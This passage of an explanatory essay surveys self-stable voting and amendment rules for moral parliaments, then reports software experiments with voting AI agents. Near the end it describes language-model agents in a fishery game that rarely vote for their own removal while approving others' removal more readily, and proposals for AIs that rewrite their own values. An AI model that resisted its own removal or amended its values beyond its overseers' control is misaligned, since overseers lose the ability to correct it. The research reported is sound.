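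A rule can easily select itself for a single set of preferences. Koray and Slinko give an example with nineteen voters and four options in which the Borda rule, plurality voting, plurality with a run-off and a rule that picks whichever option beats every other by majority each select a different winner. If the voters then choose among these four rules, each rule selects itself, because every voter ranks the rules in the same order as the options they select. A rule may fail to select itself when the list of rules leaves some options out. Gafni explains that, for rules that treat options alike and respect unanimity, Koray's condition amounts to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem then leaves only dictatorships. The Nash rule, which selects itself when the disagreement point stays fixed, escapes this result because it uses the strength of each theory's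 preferences as well as their order.

Koray and Slinko think the test is too strict to be useful, since it compares a rule with absurd rivals that no society would consider. But even if every rival must choose an option that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, the only rules that pass are dictatorship and a rule that gives one chosen voter their least preferred of those options.

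Barbera and Jackson's test is easier to pass for three reasons. The rule in force has an advantage, since a rival must win enough votes to replace it. The voters don't know which side they will be on, so they judge a quota by how it works on average. And the only rivals are other quotas, so nobody can propose a dictatorship. That restriction makes sense if every voter must have equal power, but theories in a moral parliament have different numbers of seats.

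### Theories with unequal seats

In *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules*, Azrieli and Kim (2016) extend the theory to voters with unequal weights. A change passes if the combined weight of its supporters exceeds a threshold of at least half the total. They find that only a few rules, all of a very particular form, are self-stable, and suggest that this may be why societies use more conservative rules for amendments.

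Gafni arrives at the same class of rules from different assumptions. Azrieli and Kim assume that voters' preferences are independent, and they compare weighted rules with rules of any kind, including lotteries. Gafni allows preferences to be correlated in any way, but compares weighted rules only with one another. Gafni asks whether voters would keep a rule whatever they believed about future motions, provided they all shared the same belief and voted for the status quo when indifferent.

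The answer depends on a rule's minimal winning coalitions, which are groups that can pass a motion but could not do so if any member left. A weighted rule survives under every belief exactly when none of these coalitions has more than two members. There are only four ways to meet this condition:

- one voter decides everything;
- two voters decide together, and both must agree;
- one voter has a veto but needs the support of any one of several others;
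- any two of three voters can pass a motion.

Two voters will never both vote to change a rule that gives them their way whenever they agree. When they disagree, exactly one of them wins under any rule, so no other rule can raise the sum of their scores. If one gains from a change, the other must lose.

A coalition of three has no such protection. Suppose three voters can pass a motion together but no two of them can, and that three kinds of motion are equally likely, each supported by a different pair of them and nobody else. All these motions fail, so each of the three voters gets their way a third of the time, when they oppose the motion. Under a rule that let any two of them pass a motion, each would get their way two thirds of the time. All three would therefore support switching to that rule, and their votes are enough to pass the change.

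The next table applies the condition to several moral parliaments, assuming that each theory's delegates vote as a bloc. These are new calculations.

| Seats | Share of seats needed | Minimal winning coalitions | Survives under every belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | More than half | The first theory alone | Yes |
| 40, 35, 25 | More than half | Any two | Yes |
| 40, 35, 25 | More than two thirds | The first two | Yes |
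| 40, 35, 25 | More than three quarters | All three | No |
| 50, 20, 20, 10 | More than half | The first with any other | Yes |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | More than half | First and second; first and third; the last three | No |
| Five theories with 20 each | More than half | Any three | No |

The second-to-last row shows Kira's parliament. Human Welfare has 40 seats and can win with Vertebrate Welfare or No Pork, but the three views that oppose it can also win by voting together. If Kira faced many motions that two of those three supported and everyone else opposed, the three could rewrite the rules to give themselves one vote each and Human Welfare none.

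Stability in this sense is weak evidence about whether a rule suits the agent. In the third row, virtue ethics has a quarter of the seats but no power, because the two larger theories can pass anything they agree on and nothing can pass without both. The rule survives because virtue ethics has no say in changing it. Requiring more than three quarters would give virtue ethics a veto, so motions would need unanimity, and that rule would fail the test. Three theories that were each equally likely to support or oppose any motion would get their way 62.5 percent of the time under unanimity and 75 percent under majority rule, so they would all vote to switch.

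A rule that fails the test may still survive, because the test covers every possible belief, including very unusual ones. Gafni also shows that every reasonable rule survives under at least one belief. An agent with some idea of which motions to expect could check the rule against those.

#### What indifferent voters can do

Gafni gets a much harsher result by assuming that indifferent voters might vote either way. If each voter is equally likely to be for or against any motion, and preferences are independent, the only self-maintaining rule is dictatorship. (This holds among all rules under which extra support never defeats a motion and unanimous votes always prevail.)

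A new example with three theories shows how indifference can lead there. Under majority rule, each delegate wins 75 percent of the time. Someone proposes that a motion should pass whenever the utilitarian or the Kantian supports it. Those two would still each win 75 percent of the time, because each would get every change they wanted and would block an unwanted change whenever the other also opposed it. The virtue ethicist would fall to 50 percent. The utilitarian and the Kantian are therefore indifferent to the proposal, and if both vote for it, it passes. The utilitarian can then pass any motion alone, including one to make the utilitarian sole ruler, which would raise the utilitarian's win rate from 75 to 100 percent.

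A far-sighted Kantian would vote against the proposal, for the same reason that far-sighted Kantians refused to leave virtue ethics out of a successor. Gafni discusses such voters as an extension of the model. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, treat foresight as central, because a constitutional change can open the way to further changes. Foresight might also stop the five voters from switching between quotas of two and three. The three who want to lower the quota would know that the other two could raise it again at once, so they would gain nothing lasting.

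#### Voters who want power

Hermida-Rivera (2025), in *Minimal Stable Voting Rules*, drops the probabilities altogether. The voters may not know what they will be voting on, let alone which side they will take, so they simply want as much power as possible. Four conditions describe this desire:

- No rule is better than another for some voters without being worse for others.
- Only a voter's position in the rule matters, and names don't.
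- A voter is indifferent among all rules that give that voter no power.
- Every voter prefers having some power to having none.

Most standard indices of voting power satisfy all four. A rule is minimal stable if no rival would make at least one member of some minimal winning coalition better off and none of its members worse off. This is more demanding than Barbera and Jackson's condition, under which a rival makes the current rule unstable only if everyone needed to pass the amendment strictly gains. Hermida-Rivera uses the stricter condition because members who gain can win over the indifferent ones with money or policy concessions.

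By the main theorem, a rule with only one minimal winning coalition is always minimal stable, and every minimal stable rule gives at least one voter a veto. Majority rule among three or more equal voters gives no one a veto, so it is never minimal stable.

This seems to conflict with the table, where majority rule survives in the 40/35/25 parliament, but the delegates there want something different. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, divides a total of 1 among the voters. Under majority rule it gives each theory a third, because any two can win. If the utilitarians and Kantians adopt a rule that requires both of them to agree and ignores virtue ethics, each has half. Delegates who want power therefore make this change, but delegates who want to win votes may gain nothing from it, because the two theories already get their way whenever they agree. When they disagree,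 the virtue ethicists decide under the old rule, while the new rule favours whichever of the two opposes change.

The new rule would also protect the two theories from each other, since each could veto any further change. It therefore works like the binding charter that let two theories exclude a third when a parliament designed its successor.

Hermida-Rivera's theorem covers constitutions whose amendment rule can be used to change itself as well as the ordinary voting rule, as in most real constitutions. A constitution is stable if amendments require the consent of everyone who has any power in ordinary votes, even if others must consent too. It is unstable if nobody has a veto over amendments. A constitution that uses majority rule for ordinary votes is therefore stable if amendments must be unanimous, as Barbera and Jackson also found. It is unstable if amendments need a two-thirds majority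 and the voters are individuals with one vote each.

Hermida-Rivera argues that political parties have made many real constitutions of this second kind stable. Theories whose delegates vote as blocs resemble parties, but in the 40/35/25 parliament voting as a bloc doesn't protect the smallest theory. Under a two-thirds rule, the utilitarians and Kantians could together expel the virtue ethicists, or amend the ordinary rule and take the virtue ethicists' share of the power. Protecting the smallest theory in Kira's parliament would mean requiring more than 90 seats for an amendment, which would give Animal Welfare a veto over every change to the rules.

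### Do moral theories vote like this?

#### Stakes

Barbera and Jackson assume that a voter cares as much about getting a wanted change as about stopping an unwanted one, but moral theories often weight the two differently. For example, a theory on which the agent's present life is full of serious wrongs may give great weight to reform and very little to avoiding needless changes.

Which quota a delegate prefers depends on how their theory's stakes in one kind of vote compare with its stakes in another. The choice of units doesn't matter, since each delegate compares quotas only on their own theory's scale. Suppose the Kantian in the first example scores *x* for getting a wanted change and still scores 1 for stopping an unwanted one. The Kantian's expected score is then 0.5*x* + 0.045 under a quota of one and 0.455*x* + 0.455 under majority rule. If *x* is greater than about 9.1, the Kantian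 joins the utilitarian in replacing majority rule with a quota of one. The traditionalist can then reverse that change alone, so only unanimity is self-stable.

Unequal stakes can destabilize even the combination of majority rule and unanimous amendments, which was self-stable for every set of probabilities when stakes were equal. Suppose each of three theories wants any given change with probability 0.5, and scores *x* when a change it wants passes and 1 when a change it doesn't want is stopped. Each theory expects 0.5*x* + 0.125 under a quota of one and 0.375*x* + 0.375 under majority rule. If *x* is greater than 2, all three vote to lower the quota to one.

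The agent need not regret that amendment, since every theory gains from it. But the amendment shows that the general theorem depends on equal stakes. Barbera and Jackson say that some of their other results still hold if voters who are more likely to want change also care relatively more about getting it. That condition is plausible for a reforming theory like utilitarianism, but it fails for a theory whose demands are rare but absolute.

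Kira's No Pork view is such a theory. It also doesn't fit the model because its delegates are indifferent to most motions. Koray and Slinko also mention work by Nicolas Houy in which voters judge rules by their intrinsic value, and may object to dictatorship even when they would benefit from it. Delegates for a theory that values fair procedures might vote this way in a moral parliament too.

#### Knowing the answers in advance

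Citizens may be unsure what they will want next year, but a theory's delegates already know what the theory recommends in any fully described case. If they also know which case is coming, a vote on the quota has no effect, for reasons Barbera and Jackson explain. If enough voters support a proposal to pass it, they have no reason to alter the quota and can defeat any alteration that would stop them. If too few support it, they would prefer a lower quota but lack the votes to adopt one.

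This argument covers only one vote. If the same quota will govern several known motions, the delegates can have good reasons to change it. Suppose five theories have one delegate each and use majority rule to decide three motions. Each pair among the first three delegates opposes a different motion, and everyone else supports it. Every motion will pass by three votes to two, and each of those three delegates will lose twice. They have a majority, so they can raise the quota to four, which defeats all three motions and lets each of them win twice. Gafni uses a similar argument to show that, with five or more voters, majority rule does not survive under some beliefs.

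In a moral parliament, a probability of 0.9 is best understood as the share of future motions that a theory will support. The uncertainty is about which decisions the agent will face. Barbera and Jackson assume that voters support motions independently of one another, but this is unlikely in a moral parliament because related theories tend to support the same motions. Two versions of utilitarianism might agree 95 percent of the time. Barbera and Jackson note that some forms of correlation would undermine their proofs, because a voter might no longer have a single favourite quota and like other quotas less the further they are from it. Gafni's results allow for correlation, so they are a better guide when several theories in the parliament are closely related.

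The delegates' certainty also removes a reason that citizens have for sharing power. In another of Gafni's models, members of a ruling group divide the benefits of power but also gain when the group reaches correct decisions. If each member is only somewhat likely to be right, a large group decides better than a small one, and a large ruling group can be stable. The stable group shrinks as members' judgement improves. A delegate who is certain of a moral theory expects to learn nothing from the others, although the agent, who is uncertain, might want them all to have a say.

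#### Bargaining

Finally, voters in these models don't make deals, apart from the side payments that Hermida-Rivera has in mind. In the first example, unanimity survived because the traditionalist vetoed the switch to majority rule, which would have raised the utilitarian's score by 0.445 and the Kantian's by 0.365 but lowered the traditionalist's by 0.355. The utilitarian and the Kantian might win the traditionalist's consent by promising to keep certain family customs whatever later votes decided. If the traditionalist valued that promise at more than 0.355, and the others cared little about those customs, all three would accept the switch. So a rule that is self-stable when delegates can only vote may not last if they can also trade.

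Deals can also protect a rule. In Kira's parliament, Human Welfare could give up the pie and offer No Pork a permanent ban on pork in return for a promise never to join the other two views in an amendment. No Pork would have little reason to break the promise, and the other two views have only 40 seats without No Pork's 20.

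## Moral parliaments built in software

The parliaments described so far exist only on paper, but since 2021 several groups have built parts of one in software. These range from a website for donors to teams of AI agents that vote on whether to expel each other. Whether the software follows the formal model is a separate question from whether its behaviour supports the theory, because a program can calculate the Nash solution correctly without showing that it is a good rule.

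### Same delegates, different methods

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* is a website that helps donors divide money among charitable projects. Its delegates represent worldviews, which combine moral commitments with an attitude to risk. Each worldview assigns a weight between 0 and 1 to everything that might matter, such as the welfare of fish, people not yet born, or justice. Each of the tool's 19 invented projects has a scale, which is the good it would do if all its effects counted fully, and a breakdown of who and what benefits.

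Suppose a project has a scale of 1,000, with 90 percent of the benefits going to humans and 10 percent to birds and mammals. Delegates who give humans full weight would score it 900 if they give animals no weight, and 950 if they give animals half weight. The tool adjusts similarly for the other dimensions, including when the beneficiaries live, and makes a separate adjustment for risk.

The user decides how many delegates each worldview gets and then picks an allocation method. In one published case, Rethink Priorities filled the parliament to match a 2019 survey of effective altruists, a community of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of various kinds. The delegates chose among nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. The rows of this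 table differ only in the allocation method.

| Method | What the parliament funds |
|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Prevention of global catastrophes |
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mix of causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral Marketplace | The widest mix of causes |
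| Nash bargaining | Almost the same as Moral Marketplace |

The last two methods give similar results because the tool's Nash method, like Kaczmarek and colleagues' version, starts from the Moral Marketplace's split of the budget by credence.

Only the user can choose the method, but if the delegates could, they would be voting on these differences. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a vote might go. The table shows how three groups of delegates score spending the whole budget on each cause.

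| Delegates | Catastrophes | Animals | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 who prioritise catastrophes | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 who prioritise animals | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 who prioritise health | 0 | 4 | 10 |

"My favourite theory" gives the whole budget to catastrophes, averaging gives it all to animals, and Moral Marketplace gives 45% to catastrophes, 30% to health and 25% to animals. If value is proportional to money, the health delegates score the split at 3.7 and averaging at 4, so they vote with the animal delegates and averaging wins by 11 votes to 9. If they scored spending on animals at 3 instead of 4, they would prefer the split. "My favourite theory" would then get 9 votes, Moral Marketplace 6 and averaging 5, so under plurality rule the parliament would adopt "my favourite theory", which both smaller groups like least.

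Changing the aggregation method can also give power to delegates who had almost none. Rethink Priorities describes a parliament in which a few delegates refuse to trade something off against income at any level. These delegates have very little influence if the parliament takes the median of everyone's moral weights, but could have much more under averaging or approval voting.

Factual estimates also affect which projects a voting rule favours. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for each worldview, a project to raise public awareness of existential threats does poorly under averaging, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities multiplied the project's estimated scale by ten, averaging and Nash bargaining favoured it but approval voting still did not. A delegate's view of a motion to adopt approval voting could therefore depend on a purely factual estimate.

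The tool compares several published methods, but its delegates don't engage in open-ended negotiation. Rethink Priorities also acknowledges that its scoring system may not suit some worldviews, especially deontological ones, which may be more about whether an act is permissible than how much value it produces.

### Theories trained to vote

In an earlier project, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained programs to vote on behalf of moral theories. They built small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which an agent can let a runaway trolley hit several people or intervene and harm someone else. Utilitarianism and deontology each had their own voting program, trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. Each theory's standards determined its program's rewards.

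Nash voting, one of their methods, gives every theory the same voting budget. At each step, a theory spends some of its budget on votes for or against the available actions. The software multiplies each theory's votes by its credence and carries out the action with the highest total. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, and is unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution.

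Nash voting had two serious flaws. First, it ignored the stakes when the agent faced a single trolley problem. Both theories spent their whole budgets every time, so the one with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. Nash voting became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when the agent faced two problems in a row and the theories had a reason to save votes for the later one. Second, it usually failed to compromise when the agent was also given an option that was neither theory's favourite. It sometimes selected that option when the theories had trained without knowing which opponent they would face, but otherwise it never did, apart from minor artefacts.

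The second method, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread and uses them directly as votes, so the theories can't vote tactically. It found the compromise and responded to the stakes. But when Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever choose, the agent's other choices changed. Doomsday's score under utilitarianism was so low that it widened the spread of that theory's scores, and the rescaling then shrank the theory's votes on everything else. Nash voting did not have this problem.

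The software enforces the voting rules, so these agents follow them exactly. Their failure to compromise under Nash voting supports a point from the 60/40 parliament, where delegates without enforceable deals did best by voting for their own favourite. This failure doesn't show which rule the theories would have chosen, because Ecoffet and Lehman selected the rules. They also treated credences as fixed by the designer, though they showed that a designer could change them later without retraining the agent.

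### Language models as delegates

Language models can argue in ordinary words, so they seem better suited to the debates Newberry and Ord imagined. *Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposed a parliament with delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each delegate consists of three models. One writes an answer to a moral question, another edits the other delegates' answers, and the third scores answers from 0 to 1 by its theory's standards. Every answer passes through all the other delegates' editors. The software then weights each delegate's scores by the credence in its theory, adds them up and picks the answer with the highest total.

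The delegates are supposed to believe that a lottery will decide, as in Bostrom's version. But the proposed training rewards editors when their version gets the highest total score, so they would probably learn how the software really chooses. The final step is also a form of averaging rather than a vote. Because no score can exceed 1, a theory can't win just because the stakes are enormous by its own measure.

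Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring. They showed Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 answers with human-assigned scores, then asked each chatbot to score 20 new answers for all three theories. They measured error as the sum of the squared differences between the chatbot and human scores. For comparison, the chatbots also gave each answer a single moral score.

| Chatbot | Error with a score for each theory | Error with a single score |
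|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.98 | 4.60 |
| Bard | 3.39 | 12.23 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | 10.60 |

The comparison favours the parliament because the single-score chatbots saw no examples and because a single score can't match three different targets. On one question about harmless lies, the human scores were 1, 0.1 and 0.8, so even the best single score would add 0.45 to the total error. The parliament typically missed each human score by between 0.22 and 0.25. The human scores are not very precise either, since two nearly identical answers about keeping promises received 0.8 and 0.6 for virtue ethics. No delegate wrote, edited or voted on anything, so the test doesn't show whether such a parliament would reach compromises, let alone amend its rules.

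Later experiments give reasons to doubt that a language model will faithfully represent the theory assigned to it. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, ran 120 deliberations about child welfare and housing policy. Seven evaluators were given values, such as security or simplicity, and ranked three policies after reading a debate. When all seven used the same model, they tended to favour the same policy whatever their values. When each evaluator used a different model, a measure of this clustering fell from 70.9 to 46.1 percent on child welfare and from 46.0 to 22.9 percent on housing.

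Sela then asked a stronger model to rate how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned values, and weighted the votes by these ratings. An evaluator rated 0.97 therefore had about 1.6 times the influence of one rated 0.59. Here an outside model changes the seat weights, and the delegates have no say. The weighting reduced clustering further on child welfare, to 40.8 percent. On housing, clustering rose to 26.6 percent because the evaluators with the highest ratings happened to agree.

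Discussion can also push delegates towards one theory. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that after six rounds of discussion, groups of identical models were more willing than a single model to approve breaking a moral norm for utilitarian reasons. This happened with all six models tested. A parliament made of copies of one model might therefore lean towards utilitarianism whatever its seat weights.

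Negotiations between rival theories are harder to find. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) pairs an agent that draws on documents about a framework, such as utilitarianism, care ethics or libertarianism, with an agent that has either no assigned framework or a deliberate bias, so its negotiations are not between two moral theories.

### Amendments that need someone else's approval

Two forum posts from February 2026 propose ways for an AI to change its own values. LessWrong rejected both under its rule against writing that relies heavily on AI. Neither post reports testing its amendment procedure.

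In *What Happens When You Let an AI Rewrite Its Own Moral Framework*, a pseudonymous researcher proposes letting an AI suggest a change to its moral framework whenever its principles give inadequate guidance. A panel of models from different companies then checks the suggestion for consistency, risks and difficult cases, and a majority must approve it. The panel's models don't operate under the framework, so the change doesn't affect them.

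This would remove the motive behind most of the amendments considered so far, in which delegates vote for rules that favour their own theory. It wouldn't remove biases that the panel's models share, such as a lean towards utilitarianism. Whoever chooses the panel would also have a great deal of control over which amendments pass. The post's evidence is the researcher's own account of conversations in which the AI assessed its own answers and sometimes revised them. The post gives no sample size, and none of the conversations it describes involves a panel vote.

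Parshall (2026), who wrote with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, proposes training an AI with a large population of agents, each representing one person's values. Training works on two agents at a time and makes a change only if neither ends up worse off. A fixed "anchor" prevents participants from removing one another, and everything else can change.

Protecting both members of a pair doesn't protect the others. Under plurality voting, three motions that each helped two theories and hurt the third left every theory worse off. The same would happen here if the training process took into account only the two winners each time. The ban on removal has the same weakness as a rule protecting theories in an AI's successor, because an agent can keep its place and still lose all its influence. Parshall proposes four experiments to test whether such a system would stay open to correction as it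 became more capable, but reports no results.

### Agents that vote on their own rules

In these experiments, agents vote on changes to their membership, but not on their voting rule, seat weights or disagreement point. The agents who vote on membership act for themselves, not for moral theories. Researchers have changed voting rules and vote weights themselves.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) shows what a change of voting rule could do. Three representatives, all played by the same model, voted on a plan for dividing points among their groups. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff. Ali ran 12 games with conflicting interests under both majority and unanimity rule, and played each twice with different messages. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 plans, and each of those 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Unanimity passed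 only two, and both benefited every group.

The representatives often missed agreements that bargaining theory would predict. In a game from a second study, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three representatives. One of the four plans was worth 51, 58 and 60, and the Nash formula picks it when weights are equal. The proposer instead offered a plan worth 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, and everyone got the fallback. In the final 60 games of this kind, the representatives agreed on a plan that benefited everyone only six times. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, with the payoffs, requests and voting rule unchanged. So even if delegates voted to adopt unanimity, they might not find the compromises that make it attractive.

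In other experiments, agents write rules but don't change how they vote. The agents in *NomicLaw* (2025) propose legal rules for imaginary cases and earn points when their own proposal wins, but the rules never take effect. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), Niranjani, Kumar and Tan gave six agents a blank constitution that the agents could amend by majority vote every ten turns. Its rules applied to the game the agents were playing. The researchers ran the game ten times with this constitution, ten times with no constitution, and ten times with one that a search program had developed in advance.

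In a game about contributing to a shared fund, the agents' own rules scored 0.376 for stability, compared with 0.336 for no constitution and 0.472 for the search program's rules. When the payoffs changed so that contributing destroyed value, the agents' rules scored 0.536 and the search program's scored 0.477, because the search program's rules still required everyone to contribute. This supports letting agents amend rules when circumstances change. But in 30 runs across three games, the agents never proposed costly punishment, in which a player pays to penalise another. Their closest proposals were rules such as a 5 percent penalty for low contributions. Niranjani and colleagues think groups are reluctant to authorise sanctions against their own members.

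*Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) includes instructions that let an agent edit its team's constitution and add or remove teammates, then apply all the changes with one command. The agent may skip this step only if the team has made no suggestions and it can't think of any improvement itself. Frequent changes under these instructions would therefore be poor evidence that agents want to amend their rules.

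#### Votes on expulsion

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) is the closest test of a change in membership. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven fish a round to survive. They write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. Laws can limit catches, move resources or permanently remove an agent, but they can't change the voting rule. Rehm ran each of eight models five times in each condition.

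In the harshest condition, the lake can eventually sustain a catch of only 28 fish a round, enough for four agents. Acemoglu and colleagues' model also predicts that a group of five equal members will expel exactly one. Three members could expel the other two, but any two of those three could then expel the third, so a group of three isn't safe. A group of four is safe, because expelling one of its members would take three votes and leave an unsafe group of three. (This is a new calculation, and because the members are equal, the model doesn't predict which one goes.)

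The agents rarely did this. In the standard version of the experiment, without extended reasoning or a starting treasury, they made 2,171 proposals across three levels of scarcity. Of these, 16.9 percent would have immediately removed a named agent, and only 1.6 percent of those passed. Laws with a removal clause that hadn't yet taken effect passed 7.1 percent of the time.

Those laws may have differed in other ways, so Rehm took one real law and varied only when the removal would happen. Voters approved it 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent who would leave immediately, and 55 percent of the time when the removal would come later. Showing them the law's full code didn't eliminate the difference, even though most correctly described the removal in their own words. The replay used 2,382 valid ballots and included matching laws that raised an agent's catch limit instead of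 removing the agent.

This is weak evidence against Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, because Rehm didn't instruct the agents to seek power and the theory assumes that members care only about the final result. It is better evidence that language models make poor stand-ins for the theory's far-sighted members. In a separate test, adding one sentence to the ballot could raise approval of an agent's own removal from 2.5 to 91 percent. Self-interest still mattered, since seven of the eight models were less likely to support their own law when the preview showed that it would remove them than when it would remove another agent. One model approved its own law 85 percent of the time when it removed another agent and 3 percent of the time when it removed itself.

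Agents were also less likely to try to expel one another when they had another way to survive. Rehm gave some groups in the harshest condition a treasury of 100 units, which they could distribute only by passing a law. These groups almost stopped proposing expulsions, and ten of the 40 groups reached the end with all five members.
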